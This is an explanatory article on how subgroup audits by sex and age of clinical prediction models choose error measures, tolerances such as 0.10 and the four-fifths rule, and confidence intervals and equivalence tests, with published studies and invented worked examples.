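# Small error gaps by sex and age in clinical prediction models: what subgroup audits can and cannot show

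## How a prediction model is checked for equal error

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's present condition or future outcome from recorded data, such as age, symptoms, blood pressure and family history. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that the patient has a disease now, and prognostic models estimate the chance that something will happen within a stated time. One example in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) is PREDICT, which estimates the five-year survival of women with early breast cancer. The paper reports more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 400 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but very few reach routine practice.

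A model that does well on average can still do badly for some patients. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example in which 90 of 100 test cases come from group A and 10 from group B. The system gets every A case right and every B case wrong, so its overall accuracy is 90%. Researchers who publish a clinical prediction model therefore often report its errors separately for women and men and for younger and older patients. The reporting checklist for such studies, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), now includes performance in key subgroups. Comparing a model's errors between groups in this way is a subgroup audit. Barocas and colleagues avoid the word "audit" because in other industries it means an official examination with agreed actors and responsibilities, and comparing error rates is at most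 one part of that.

### From a risk to a flag

Most clinical prediction models output a risk, the probability that a patient has or will have the outcome. Some instead output a quantity, such as blood pressure or fat mass (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*). A risk of 0.12 does not by itself determine what to do, so the people who use a model often set a threshold. Patients whose risk reaches the threshold are flagged for some action, such as a referral or a treatment.

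Choosing a threshold means weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of unnecessary treatment. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, which estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Guidance often recommends a threshold of 10%. A surgeon who follows it accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour, which amounts to treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unneeded advanced operation. When clinicians in different countries were asked what they would accept, they gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. Riley and colleagues want researchers to choose the threshold with clinical experts and patients before the analysis.

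Van Calster and colleagues applied ADNEX to 894 women, of whom 434 turned out to have a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold the flags and the outcomes fell like this:

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

The table gives four measures. An event is a patient who has the predicted outcome, here a woman with a malignant tumour. Sensitivity is the share of events that the model flags, 414 of 434, or 95%. The false negative rate is one minus sensitivity, the 20 missed cancers out of 434, or 5%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags, 164 of 460, or 36%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, 414 of 578, or 72%.

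Sensitivity and the false positive rate are calculated down the columns, which group women by outcome, and nobody knows the outcome when the model makes its prediction. Positive predictive value is calculated along the top row, among the women the model flagged, and the doctor and patient do know about the flag. All four numbers are for a single threshold. With a lower one, ADNEX would flag more women, catch at least as many cancers and raise at least as many false alarms.

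AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX scored 0.91. The AUC depends only on the order of the risks. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, though no woman would then come near the 10% threshold.

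Such a division would ruin calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. ADNEX underestimated risk overall, as the 894 women had 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of their predicted risks. A model can also be miscalibrated in a particular group. Collins and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the Framingham score overpredicted cardiovascular risk in men of all ages.

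For a model that predicts a quantity, the usual summary of error is mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of direction. If a model predicts one patient's blood pressure 10 units too high and another's 6 units too low, its mean absolute error is 8. A model that predicts both patients' blood pressure 8 units too low also has a mean absolute error of 8.

### The steps of an audit

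An audit needs few inputs. The software package that Smith, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) describe in *fairmetrics* uses a table of predicted risks, true outcomes and group membership. The calculation takes seconds, and the auditor's decisions before and after it have much more influence on the verdict.

The auditor starts by fixing the model and the test patients. The test patients' data should have played no part in building the model, because a model nearly always looks better on its own training data. Collins and colleagues measured this effect by refitting a model of death after injury to samples of different sizes from a trial of 20,207 patients and scoring each fit on the same patients it had learned from. In the small samples the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, against 0.815 for the model built on the whole trial. The test patients should also resemble the people the model will be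 used for, including in age. UK Biobank, a large research cohort, enrolled only people aged 40 to 69, so Riley and colleagues warn that a test on it leaves the model's validity for anyone younger or older uncertain.

Next the auditor splits the test patients into groups. Sex usually gives two, but the auditor chooses how many age groups to use, and published bands vary widely. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) uses 18–39, 40–59, and 60 and over for a diabetes model. *A Flexible-Horizon Clinical Decision Support Model for Dementia Early Detection* uses 18–44, 45–65 and over 65, and *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* uses 18–24, 25–54 and over 55 for a model of opioid treatment. A wide top band can hide poor performance in the oldest patients. An intensive-care model in *Early radiology reports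 and ECG machine measurements*, which predicts death within 30 days, did worst in patients aged 80 or older. A single band for everyone over 60 would have averaged them with people the model may have ranked much better. Splitting by sex and age at once, so that women over 80 form their own group, finds more such problems but leaves fewer patients in each group.

The auditor then chooses a fairness measure, and a threshold if the measure needs one. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) found 63 fairness measures in 42 articles, and 33 of the measures depend on a threshold. The choice of measure can change the audit's result, as the dementia model shows. Its sensitivity was 0.886 in men and 0.849 in women, a gap of under 4 percentage points. But it also flagged about 26% of the men without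 dementia and 15% of the women without it, a gap of nearly 11 points. An auditor who accepts gaps up to 10 points would pass this model on sensitivity and fail it on the false positive rate. Some auditors report the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of those two gaps. Matos and colleagues advise against measures that combine the two rates, because the reader can no longer tell which kind of error produced the number.

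Auditors set the threshold in several ways, many of which take little account of the effects on patients. For the diabetes model, the researchers chose the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag) minus one. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which is almost never true in medicine. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) uses a threshold that gives a sensitivity of at least 0.85, and its main measure of disparity is the gap in sensitivity between the sexes. Van Calster and colleagues are also sceptical of setting a minimum sensitivity, because the same minimum can imply very different trade-offs between harms depending on how common the disease is.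 The choice of threshold can affect the gap, because two groups with equal sensitivity at one threshold may differ at another.

An auditor compares the error rates of two groups by taking their difference or their ratio. Smith and colleagues report both for a model of death within 28 days, which they trained on 700 patients with respiratory failure and tested on the other 1,076. At a threshold of 0.41, the model missed 38% of the women who died and 62% of the men, a difference of 24 points and a ratio of 0.61, both of which look bad. The false positive rates were 8% in women and 3% in men. The difference is 5 points, which many audits would accept, but the ratio is 2.67, so women who survived were more than two and a half times as likely to get a false alarm as men who survived. When both rates are low, differences shrink and ratios grow, so an auditor who reports only one of them favours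 one conclusion.

An auditor can measure the gap between two sexes by comparing one with the other, but with four or five age bands the auditor has to choose a reference group. The intensive-care audit compared every band with the whole test set. The model's AUC was 0.853 in patients aged 80 or older and 0.897 overall, a shortfall of 0.044. The shortfall would have been 0.102 against the band with the highest AUC, patients aged 18 to 49 (0.955). Using the whole test set as the reference makes gaps look smaller because it includes the group being checked.

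The last step is to set the tolerance, the largest gap the auditor will accept as parity. The intensive-care audit flagged a group if its AUC fell more than 0.03 below the overall value. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* uses a tolerance of 0.05 for a model that detects obstructive lung disease from chest X-rays, which had a sensitivity of 0.74 in men and 0.65 in women. For ratios the customary limit is 0.8, which comes from a US employment guideline known as the four-fifths rule. *Label leakage unmasked* (2026) applies this limit to the rates at which an autism-screening model flags two groups. No general principle makes one of these numbers right. Matos and colleagues note that a difference of 0.10 in AUC can mean something quite different between 0.90 and 0.80 than between 0.70 and 0.60.

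Audits differ more in how they word their conclusions than in how they calculate their results. The autism-screening study presents its figures only as description, not as proof of bias or fairness. *Multimodal Survival Modeling and Fairness-Aware Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), a breast cancer study, is more confident and concludes that its results suggest "the absence of extreme subgroup bias". Its 40 to 50 age band had 63 patients, which implies about 11 events at the stated prevalence of 17.5%. The AUC in that band was high, at 0.969, but the calibration slope was 0.233. This slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread as widely as they should be and falls below 1 when they are too extreme. The low value seems inconsistent with the study's remark that no subgroup showed severe distortion in the slope, although 11 events are too few to show whether the slope was really distorted.

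Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory from confirmatory evaluations, which helps in interpreting such verdicts. Researchers use an exploratory evaluation to find disparities that deserve a closer look. A confirmatory evaluation is meant to give conclusive evidence, so researchers must state their hypothesis in advance and account for everything else that could affect performance. Barocas and colleagues think most well-known evaluations are exploratory, and the researchers behind the dementia and intensive-care models use that word for their own subgroup results. Declaring a model fair is a confirmatory claim, which requires more evidence than an exploratory audit can give.

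### Eighty women and seventy-six men

An invented example, simpler than any of the published ones, helps test what passing an audit shows. A model predicts an outcome in 1,000 women and 1,000 men whose data were not used to develop it. The outcome occurs in 100 patients of each sex, and at the chosen threshold the model flags 80 of those women and 76 of those men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
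| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Events | 100 | 100 |
| Events flagged | 80 | 76 |
| Events missed | 20 | 24 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 76% |

Sensitivity differs by 4 percentage points between men and women. The auditor has set a tolerance of 10 points, so the model passes, and the paper presenting it will probably report similar performance in both sexes.

The same counts can be described in other ways. The ratio of the men's sensitivity to the women's is 0.95, well above 0.8. The model misses 24% of the men's events and 20% of the women's, so its miss rate is a fifth higher for men. Each sex's sensitivity is only 2 points from the overall 78%, so an auditor with a strict tolerance of 3 points would fail the model on the gap between the sexes but pass it on the distance from the average. All of these descriptions are correct, and all use only the 200 patients who had the event, because sensitivity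 does not depend on the other 1,800. The 4-point gap is also an estimate, and simply comparing it with 10 ignores the interval around it.

The question is whether a pass like this one shows that the model is equally reliable for women and men, so that both have equal reason to trust a flag, the lack of one, or a stated risk of 20%. The same question arises when a model passes a comparison of younger and older patients.

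## What published audits measure and how they set a tolerance

The hypothetical model that flagged 80 of 100 events in women and 76 of 100 in men passed because the auditor had chosen sensitivity as the measure and 10 percentage points as the tolerance. Another auditor could have chosen a different measure and tolerance. Several teams have reviewed the measures researchers use to compare groups, and researchers sometimes give a reason for their tolerance in a paper's methods section.

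### Error rates are common and calibration is rare

*Unmasking Bias in AI* (2023) is a systematic review of models built on electronic health records. Twelve of its studies (60%) used fairness metrics, of which nine compared error rates between groups and one compared calibration. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) covers 272 papers. Of these, 184 (67.6%) used performance-based metrics, which compare a measure such as accuracy or sensitivity between groups, and only 9 considered calibration.

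*A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) extended the count to 467 papers, with a search that ran to September 2024. Of the 435 papers that assessed fairness between groups, 79.5% used performance-based metrics and 3.2% used calibration. Over all 467 papers, the shares are 74% and 3.0%, compared with 67.6% and 3.3% in the earlier version. The collection grew by almost 200 papers, but the share that looked at calibration hardly changed. A patient who hears that her risk is 20% cannot tell from a comparison of sensitivity whether that figure is as accurate for women as for men.

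Liu and colleagues found sex or gender in 241 of these papers (51.6%) and age in 141 (30.2%). They counted sex and gender together because authors often did not say which they meant. They seldom found papers that looked at combinations such as older women. There is therefore less evidence about age, and each study of it also has to divide its patients among several age bands.

All these papers are about fairness, so the percentages only cover researchers who had already decided to check for it. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* instead covers 45 high-impact papers that present or study prediction models, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. None of them evaluated a fairness metric, though 26% of the cardiovascular papers and 9% of the COVID-19 papers used separate models for men and women. Separate models may well improve the predictions for each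 sex, but readers can't tell whether the two models are equally good unless the paper compares their errors.

Matos and colleagues reviewed the metrics themselves, screening 820 records from 2014 to 2024 and ending with 42 articles, 23 of which they found by following citations. They list 63 metrics that an auditor could use but do not report how often auditors use each one. Twenty of the 42 articles came from AI research, and only 19 of the 63 metrics had a definition written for health care. Five metrics compare calibration, and only one, subgroup net benefit, concerns clinical utility. It weighs the benefit of correct flags against the harm of false ones at a threshold that should be chosen for clinical reasons.

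They also graded the metrics, and they recommend comparing AUC between groups only if the auditor also compares calibration, with a calibration plot for each group. They advise against equalized odds, though Liu and colleagues found in their 2024 count that it and equal opportunity (a comparison of sensitivity alone) were the most popular performance-based metrics. They also advise against comparing overall accuracy, partly because accuracy treats a missed case and a false alarm as the same error.

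Matos and colleagues report that fairness metrics rarely come with confidence intervals and that how many patients an audit needs is still largely an open question in the literature. They consider intervals essential because the groups usually differ in size and some are very small.

### What the checklists leave to the author

Reporting guidelines do not help much with choosing a tolerance. Matos and colleagues considered the TRIPOD+AI checklist, FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline on trustworthy AI in health care, and STANDING Together, recommendations on diversity in health data. They judged that these guidelines treat fairness with "minimal specificity". They attributed this to an incomplete understanding of the metrics, which makes definite recommendations hard to write.

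In a study from Nanjing, *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment*, Zhang (2026) built a model to identify older people who may need a proper cognitive assessment. The model uses activity data from a hip-worn device and neighbourhood data such as transit stops. The study had 421 participants, 126 of them in the test set. Zhang followed TRIPOD+AI and set a tolerance of 0.10 for the equalized odds difference before the analysis, but gave no source or clinical reason for the number.

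Fixing the 0.10 tolerance in advance was good practice because it stopped Zhang from choosing a number that suited the results. But the tolerance covered only one measure. The model's AUC was 0.990 in the 77 people aged 60 to 69 and 0.868 in the 45 people aged 70 to 79, and Zhang still described discrimination as broadly comparable between subgroups. The gap of 0.122 would have exceeded the tolerance if it had applied to AUC, though with groups this small the gap may be partly chance.

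Unlike most auditors, Zhang did further work when a gap exceeded the 0.10 tolerance, trying separate thresholds for each group and giving some patients more weight in training. The separate thresholds narrowed some gaps but modestly reduced accuracy.

### Where 0.10 and 0.80 come from

*Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning* (El Othmani and Naouali, 2026) presents a model that estimates pain from facial expressions and body signals such as heart rate. The model is meant for patients who cannot describe their pain, such as newborns and people with advanced dementia. Its equalized odds difference was 0.04 between the sexes and at most 0.08 between age groups. El Othmani and Naouali treat their tolerance as an established standard, noting that all their values fall below "the medical AI fairness threshold of 0.10" and citing their reference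 41.

Reference 41 is a 2018 update on the diagnosis, risk stratification and management of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Such an article is very unlikely to set a limit on the difference in prediction error between women and men, so the citation is probably a mistake. The intended source may set one, but readers can't identify that source from the paper. El Othmani and Naouali do warn that several of their groups were too small to rule out smaller disparities.

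Neither paper, then, gives a clinical reason for 0.10. It is a round number, and that may be the whole explanation.

The other common tolerance is a ratio. Goodman‐Meza, Martinello and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, asked language models to identify people who inject drugs from the hospital discharge summaries of 859 patients in Sydney. The researchers accepted ratios between groups from 0.80 to 1.25 under what they call the "80% rule". The best model had a sensitivity of 85.4% in women and 80.2% in men, a ratio of 0.94, so it passed on sex. It failed on age, because its sensitivity was 53.6% in patients aged 52 or older and 88.4% in younger ones, a ratio of 0.61. Only 28 of the older patients injected drugs, so that ratio is uncertain. The upper limit of 1.25 had no effect on any result, since the researchers always divided the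 lower value by the higher one.

The 80% rule, or four-fifths rule, comes from a hiring guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles discrimination at work. It compares the rates at which an employer selects applicants from different groups. If one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest rate, investigators may look for disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group. For example, if an employer hires 30% of the men who apply and 21% of the women, the ratio is 0.70, so investigators may ask why, and they may find a good reason.

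Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, trace the rule to this guideline. They report a 2024 critique by Watkins and Chen that the rule marks one point at which people may begin a manual, qualitative investigation, but machine-learning researchers have used it to decide whether a model is fair. Matos and colleagues write that the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient to represent US disparate impact law, so an employer could be liable at a ratio of 0.85 or not liable at 0.75. They consider another metric, conditional statistical parity, a better fit for European non-discrimination law. It compares how often a model flags patients from different groups who are alike in legitimate respects, such as their other illnesses.

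Clinical audits have changed the rule considerably. In hiring it compares selection rates, and the nearest equivalent in a clinical model is the share of patients flagged. Goodman‐Meza and colleagues applied it to sensitivity, positive predictive value and several other measures. A ratio below 0.80 was originally a reason to investigate further, but many auditors now stop investigating if the ratio is above 0.80. The upper limit of 1.25 was also added later, and Watson and colleagues calculate it as 1 divided by 0.80 so that the same tolerance applies whichever group does worse.

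Watson and colleagues report the critique but still use 0.80 to 1.25 in their own calculations, so that readers can compare the results with other machine-learning work. They add that any real application needs a margin based on ethical and clinical judgement. Comparability is a sensible reason to keep the range, but it also keeps a convention in use after people have stopped defending it.

### The same errors on different scales

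Even if auditors agreed on a ratio of 0.80, the result would depend on which rate they compared. In an example from Watson and colleagues, a model's sensitivity is 75% in one group and 90% in another. The ratio of the sensitivities is 0.83, which passes, but the ratio of the false negative rates (25% and 10%) is 2.5, which fails badly. The difference between groups is 15 percentage points in both cases, so the model fails a 10-point tolerance with either rate.

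Accepting a ratio of 0.80 between two groups' sensitivities is more lenient than accepting a ratio of 1.25 between their false negative rates whenever sensitivity in the better-served group exceeds about 56%. If that sensitivity is s, the first rule allows the other group's sensitivity to be lower by up to 0.20 × s, and the second by up to 0.25 × (1 − s). These limits are equal when s is 5/9, and as s rises, the first grows while the second shrinks.

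| Sensitivity in the better-served group | Lowest pass in the other group: ratio of sensitivities at least 0.80 | Lowest pass: ratio of false negative rates at most 1.25 | Lowest pass: difference at most 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 37.5% | 40% |
| 75% | 60% | 68.8% | 65% |
| 90% | 72% | 87.5% | 80% |
| 95% | 76% | 93.8% | 85% |

At 50% sensitivity, the three methods give nearly the same result. At 95%, a model can pass on the ratio of sensitivities while missing 24 of every 100 events in one group and 5 in the other. On the ratio of false negative rates, it fails if it misses more than 6.25 of every 100 events in the first group. The ratio of sensitivities is most lenient when sensitivity is high, which is what researchers want when a missed case is dangerous.

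The sensitivities and case numbers in the drug-use study imply that the model missed 7 of 48 women (14.6%) and 20 of 101 men (19.8%). The ratio of those rates, men to women, is 1.36, outside the range of 0.80 to 1.25 that Goodman‐Meza and colleagues set. The model passed on sex because they used the ratio of sensitivities, and it would have failed if they had used the ratio of missed-case rates. Both results are uncertain because the model missed 27 patients in total.

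Their table has another instance in its comparison of demographic parity, the measure closest to the original rule. Demographic parity compares how often a model flags each group. The table's values, 0.756 for patients under 52 and 0.964 for older patients, match the shares of patients the model did not flag. Their ratio is 0.784, just under the limit. The model flagged about 108 of 443 younger patients (24.4%) and 15 of 416 older ones (3.6%), so the ratio of the flagging rates is 0.15.

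Neither ratio proves that the model is unfair. The researchers reviewed the records and found that 27% of the younger patients and 7% of the older ones injected drugs, so a model that made no mistakes would have a ratio of about 0.25. Matos and colleagues point out that a perfect model can fail a comparison of flag rates when prevalence differs between groups. Many diseases become much more common with age, so a good model will often fail an audit by age that applies the four-fifths rule to flag rates.

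A ratio between two groups depends on whether the auditor divides their sensitivities or their false negative rates. A difference is the same size for both rates, and so is an odds ratio, apart from its direction. The odds are the probability of a flag divided by the probability of no flag, so a sensitivity of 75% means odds of 3. Watson and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity is 75% in one group, a range of 0.80 to 1.25 on the odds ratio passes only sensitivities from about 71% to 79% in the other. The same range on the ratio of sensitivities passes anything from 60% to 94%. The odds ratio is much stricter, and an audit that uses it needs far more patients. The odds ratio is also harder to explain to a clinician, which is one reason Watson and colleagues keep to simple ratios.

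### Setting a tolerance from missed cancers

Watson and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance by first asking how many extra missed cancers would be acceptable. Suppose a model finds 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in another. The ratio is exactly 0.80, so the model just passes the four-fifths rule, but it misses 19 more cancers per 100 in the second group, which they think would probably be clinically and ethically unacceptable. If no more than 5 extra missed cancers per 100 are tolerable, the model must find at least 90 in the second group, and 90 divided by 95 is 0.947. They round this to 0.95 and call it a "nineteen-twentieths" margin.

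Converting the tolerance to a ratio causes two problems. Because 0.947 is slightly below 0.95, a strict auditor would reject the 90 cancers that the clinicians had said they could accept. A fixed ratio also permits a different number of extra missed cases depending on the model's sensitivity. A ratio of 0.95 allows a shortfall of 4.75 per 100 at a sensitivity of 95%, 4 at 80%, and only 3 at 60%. The invented model from the previous section has a ratio of exactly 0.95, so it only just meets this margin, although it misses only 4 more events per 100 in men and so satisfies the original limit of 5. Keeping the tolerance as a number of patients avoids both problems. Watson and colleagues also mention that clinicians may find differences in proportions easier to interpret.

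The margin of 5 in 100 is an illustration, not based on a survey of clinicians or patients. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may not know how to reason about margins for model fairness, so they recommend discussing them in concrete counts. In a group with 10,000 cancers, 5 in 100 would mean 500 more missed. They also acknowledge that a small bias may compound injustice when a model operates at a large scale, which they see as an argument for strict margins.

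They also think different measures should have different margins. Sensitivity should take priority when missed cases do more harm, and the false positive rate and positive predictive value should take priority when unnecessary follow-up is the main burden. Most auditors who use the equalized odds difference set one tolerance for both sensitivity and the false positive rate. For the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, with 434 women who had malignant tumours and 460 who had benign ones, a sensitivity 10 points lower would mean about 43 more missed cancers, and a false positive rate 10 points higher would mean 46 more unnecessary advanced operations. The 10% threshold implies that one missed cancer is as harmful as nine unnecessary operations, so the 43 missed cancers would be as harmful as about 390 operations. By that weighting, the sensitivity gap is more than eight times as harmful as the false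 positive gap, but a tolerance of 0.10 applies equally to both.

Equal gaps in sensitivity and the false positive rate do the same harm only when the decision threshold equals the prevalence. In the invented example, each sex had 100 events and 900 patients without the event, so a 10-point gap means 10 missed events for sensitivity and 90 false alarms for the false positive rate. These do equal harm at a threshold of 10%, which treats one missed event as being as bad as nine false alarms. A single tolerance for both rates makes sense in that case, though an auditor who borrowed 0.10 from an earlier paper would have arrived at it by luck. Prevalence usually differs between age bands, so a single tolerance may suit one band but not the next.

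Watson and colleagues list other ways that statisticians have justified margins, such as choosing a trivially small effect, following related studies, or taking about a third of the effect that an earlier trial expected to find. They also repeat a warning against the "thoughtless application" of such methods. Following related studies would be difficult in this field, because Liu and colleagues found that 226 of the 241 public datasets in the fairness literature had been used in fewer than five papers each. Asking clinicians is not yet routine either. Only 33 of the 467 papers recorded clinicians' involvement, mostly to judge model outputs or take part in experiments on decision support. Liu and colleagues did not list setting a tolerance among the clinicians' roles.

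An auditor can also derive the margin from the available data. For a model of colorectal cancer recurrence, Watson and colleagues calculated that the available sample could support a margin as narrow as 0.918 to 1.089 for sensitivity. Such a calculation shows which gaps the data can rule out, but not which gaps patients would accept. Watson and colleagues prefer to set the margin first and then determine the sample size.

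### A gap or a minimum

A tolerance on the gap between groups does not measure how well a model performs for any group. Suppose one model detects 95 of 100 events in men and 88 of 100 in women, and another detects 80 of 100 in each. With a tolerance of 5 points, the first model fails and the second passes, even though the second is worse for both sexes. Partly to avoid such results, Matos and colleagues argue that researchers should not pursue parity at all costs. They would instead define fairness as a minimum acceptable performance for every group, guided by clinical relevance and known health disparities. With a minimum of 85 of 100, the first model would pass and the second would fail.

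There are objections to relying on a minimum alone. Matos and colleagues themselves note that unequal benefit can be a problem even when a model helps every group. Models tend to get worse once hospitals start using them, as patients and practice change, and the group that gained least at the start may be the first to lose the benefit, so the gap is worth monitoring even after the model has met the minimum. Van Calster and colleagues' objection to a minimum sensitivity also applies here. If the disease is rarer at 45 than at 80 and the false positive rates are similar, doctors using a single minimum for both ages would have to accept many more false alarms per case found in the younger group.

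## What sample size and confidence intervals allow an audit to conclude

A tolerance of 10 points applies to the gap between all the women and all the men the model will serve, but the auditor sees the gap in only one test set. A second test set from the same hospitals would give a different gap. In the invented example, the model flagged 80 of 100 events in women and 76 of 100 in men. Before comparing that 4-point gap with the tolerance, the auditor needs to know how far it could be from the true gap.

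Published audits often leave out the information readers need to judge what the results support. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 systematic review, took subgroup or fairness figures from 46 records. Only 12 records gave the group sizes, the uncertainty and, where the measure needed one, the decision threshold.

### The interval around a gap

Suppose the true sensitivity in women is p₁ and the test set contains n₁ women with the event. The observed sensitivity varies from one test set to the next with a standard error of √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁), which is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. The women and the men are different people, so the two estimates err independently and their squared standard errors add:

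standard error of the gap = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The true values of p₁ and p₂ are unknown, so the auditor uses the observed ones. For the invented model, the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.76 × 0.24/100) = √0.003424, or 0.0585. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, and over many repeated studies about 95% of such intervals contain the true gap. Here it runs from −7.5 to +15.5 points, where a negative gap means the model does better in men.

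So the data do not exclude a gap above the 10-point tolerance. A model with a true gap of 12 points would show a gap of 4 or less in about one test set in ten. The audit passed because the observed gap of 4 points was within the tolerance, but this result from 200 events is weak evidence that the gap would stay within it over the next 200.

For sensitivity, the n in the formula is the number of events in each sex. The example has 1,000 patients of each sex but only 100 events, and an auditor who uses 1,000 as n gets an interval from 0.4 to 7.6 points. The auditor would then conclude that the model is better in women and that the gap is within tolerance, but the data support neither conclusion. The false positive rate is calculated from the patients without the event. If the model flags 15% of the 900 women and 900 men without the event, the interval for the gap in false positive rates extends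 only 3.3 points either way, compared with 11.5 for sensitivity. A large cohort can therefore be a small sample for the measure that matters most. At a prevalence of 1%, 20,000 patients split evenly by sex also include only 100 events in each sex.

### Why a non-significant difference is not parity

Many auditors test the gap for statistical significance. The usual test rejects the null hypothesis of no gap if the observed gap would be unusual when no true gap exists. The gap in the invented model has a p-value of 0.49, so an auditor would report no significant difference between the sexes. Watson and colleagues call reading such a result as parity "erroneous" and say the mistake has persisted for decades. In a small test set, even a large gap may not be significant, because chance alone can easily produce one.

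Power is the probability that a test reaches its conclusion when that conclusion is true. Suppose the model's true sensitivity is 80% in women and 70% in men, and the test set again has 100 events in each group. The standard error of the gap is 6.1 points, so an observed gap is significant only if it exceeds 11.9 points. Because the true gap is 10 points, this happens in only about 38% of audits. The other 62% find no significant gap, even though the model misses 10 more events per 100 in men than in women.

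To detect that gap with the usual 80% power, the auditor needs about 290 events in each sex, or 2,900 women and 2,900 men at a prevalence of 10%. With 100 events in each sex, the test reaches 80% power only for gaps of about 18 points or more, such as 80% versus 62%. This creates an awkward incentive to test fewer patients, because a smaller sample makes an auditor more likely to find no significant difference and call the model fair.

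*Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) presents a model that predicts which people with mild memory and thinking problems will develop Alzheimer's disease. Its AUC was 0.841 in men (95% interval 0.803 to 0.877) and 0.884 in women (0.844 to 0.921). The paper reports no statistically significant disparity because these intervals overlap, but notes that the cohort's limited diversity constrains its conclusions. Assessing parity requires an interval around the gap itself. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.019 and 0.020, so the AUC advantage of 0.043 for women has a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.10. The false negative rate was 18.6% in men and 15.8% in women, and the same calculation gives an interval for that gap from about −6.6 to +12.2 points. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.05 for AUC or 10 points for the false negative rate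 could not conclude parity on either measure, because both intervals extend beyond those limits.

Whether two confidence intervals overlap is also a poor test of significance. Suppose the sensitivity in each sex has an interval of ±4 points. The gap between them then has an interval of ±5.7 points (4 × √2), so a gap of 7 points is significant even though the two separate intervals overlap, as they do for any gap below 8 points.

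El Othmani and Naouali found no statistically significant differences between groups in their pain model, and they report the power of each comparison beside its result. Power was 58% to 65% in their smallest groups, one of which had 26 elderly participants, and they write that a true disparity of the assumed size could plausibly have gone undetected there. A power figure means little unless the reader knows the gap it refers to, because a group of 26 gives high power to detect an enormous gap and almost none to detect a small one.

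### Testing for parity directly

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor starts from the hypothesis that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, called the equivalence margin in this test, and concludes parity only if the test rejects that hypothesis.

The model could be worse by more than the 10-point margin in either sex, so the auditor runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. The null hypotheses are that the model is at least 10 points worse in women and that it is at least 10 points worse in men. The auditor must reject both to conclude that the gap is within the margin. For the invented model, the observed gap is 14 points from the limit on the women's side, or 2.39 standard errors, which is more than the 1.645 required. It is 6 points from the limit on the men's side, or 1.03 standard errors, which is too few. The auditor can therefore rule out a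 shortfall of 10 points in women but not in men.

A shorter, equivalent method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap and check that it lies wholly inside the margin. A 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end, which matches the two tests at 5%. The chance of wrongly concluding parity stays at 5% because the true gap cannot lie beyond both ends of the margin at once. In the example, the 90% interval runs from −5.6 to +13.6 points.

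The position of the interval gives more possible verdicts than pass and fail, as four invented audits with a 10-point margin show:

| Events flagged in women | Events flagged in men | Gap | 90% interval | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 76 of 100 | 4 points | −5.6 to 13.6 | Nothing about the margin, or even about which sex does better |
| 800 of 1,000 | 760 of 1,000 | 4 points | 1.0 to 7.0 | Parity within the margin, with a small real gap |
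| 800 of 1,000 | 680 of 1,000 | 12 points | 8.8 to 15.2 | A real gap, which may or may not exceed the margin |
| 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 30 points | 19.5 to 40.5 | A gap larger than the margin |

The top two rows have the same gap, so an auditor who compared only the gap with the tolerance would treat them alike. The second row is the only one of the four that supports parity, yet it would fail a conventional audit that tests for statistical significance.

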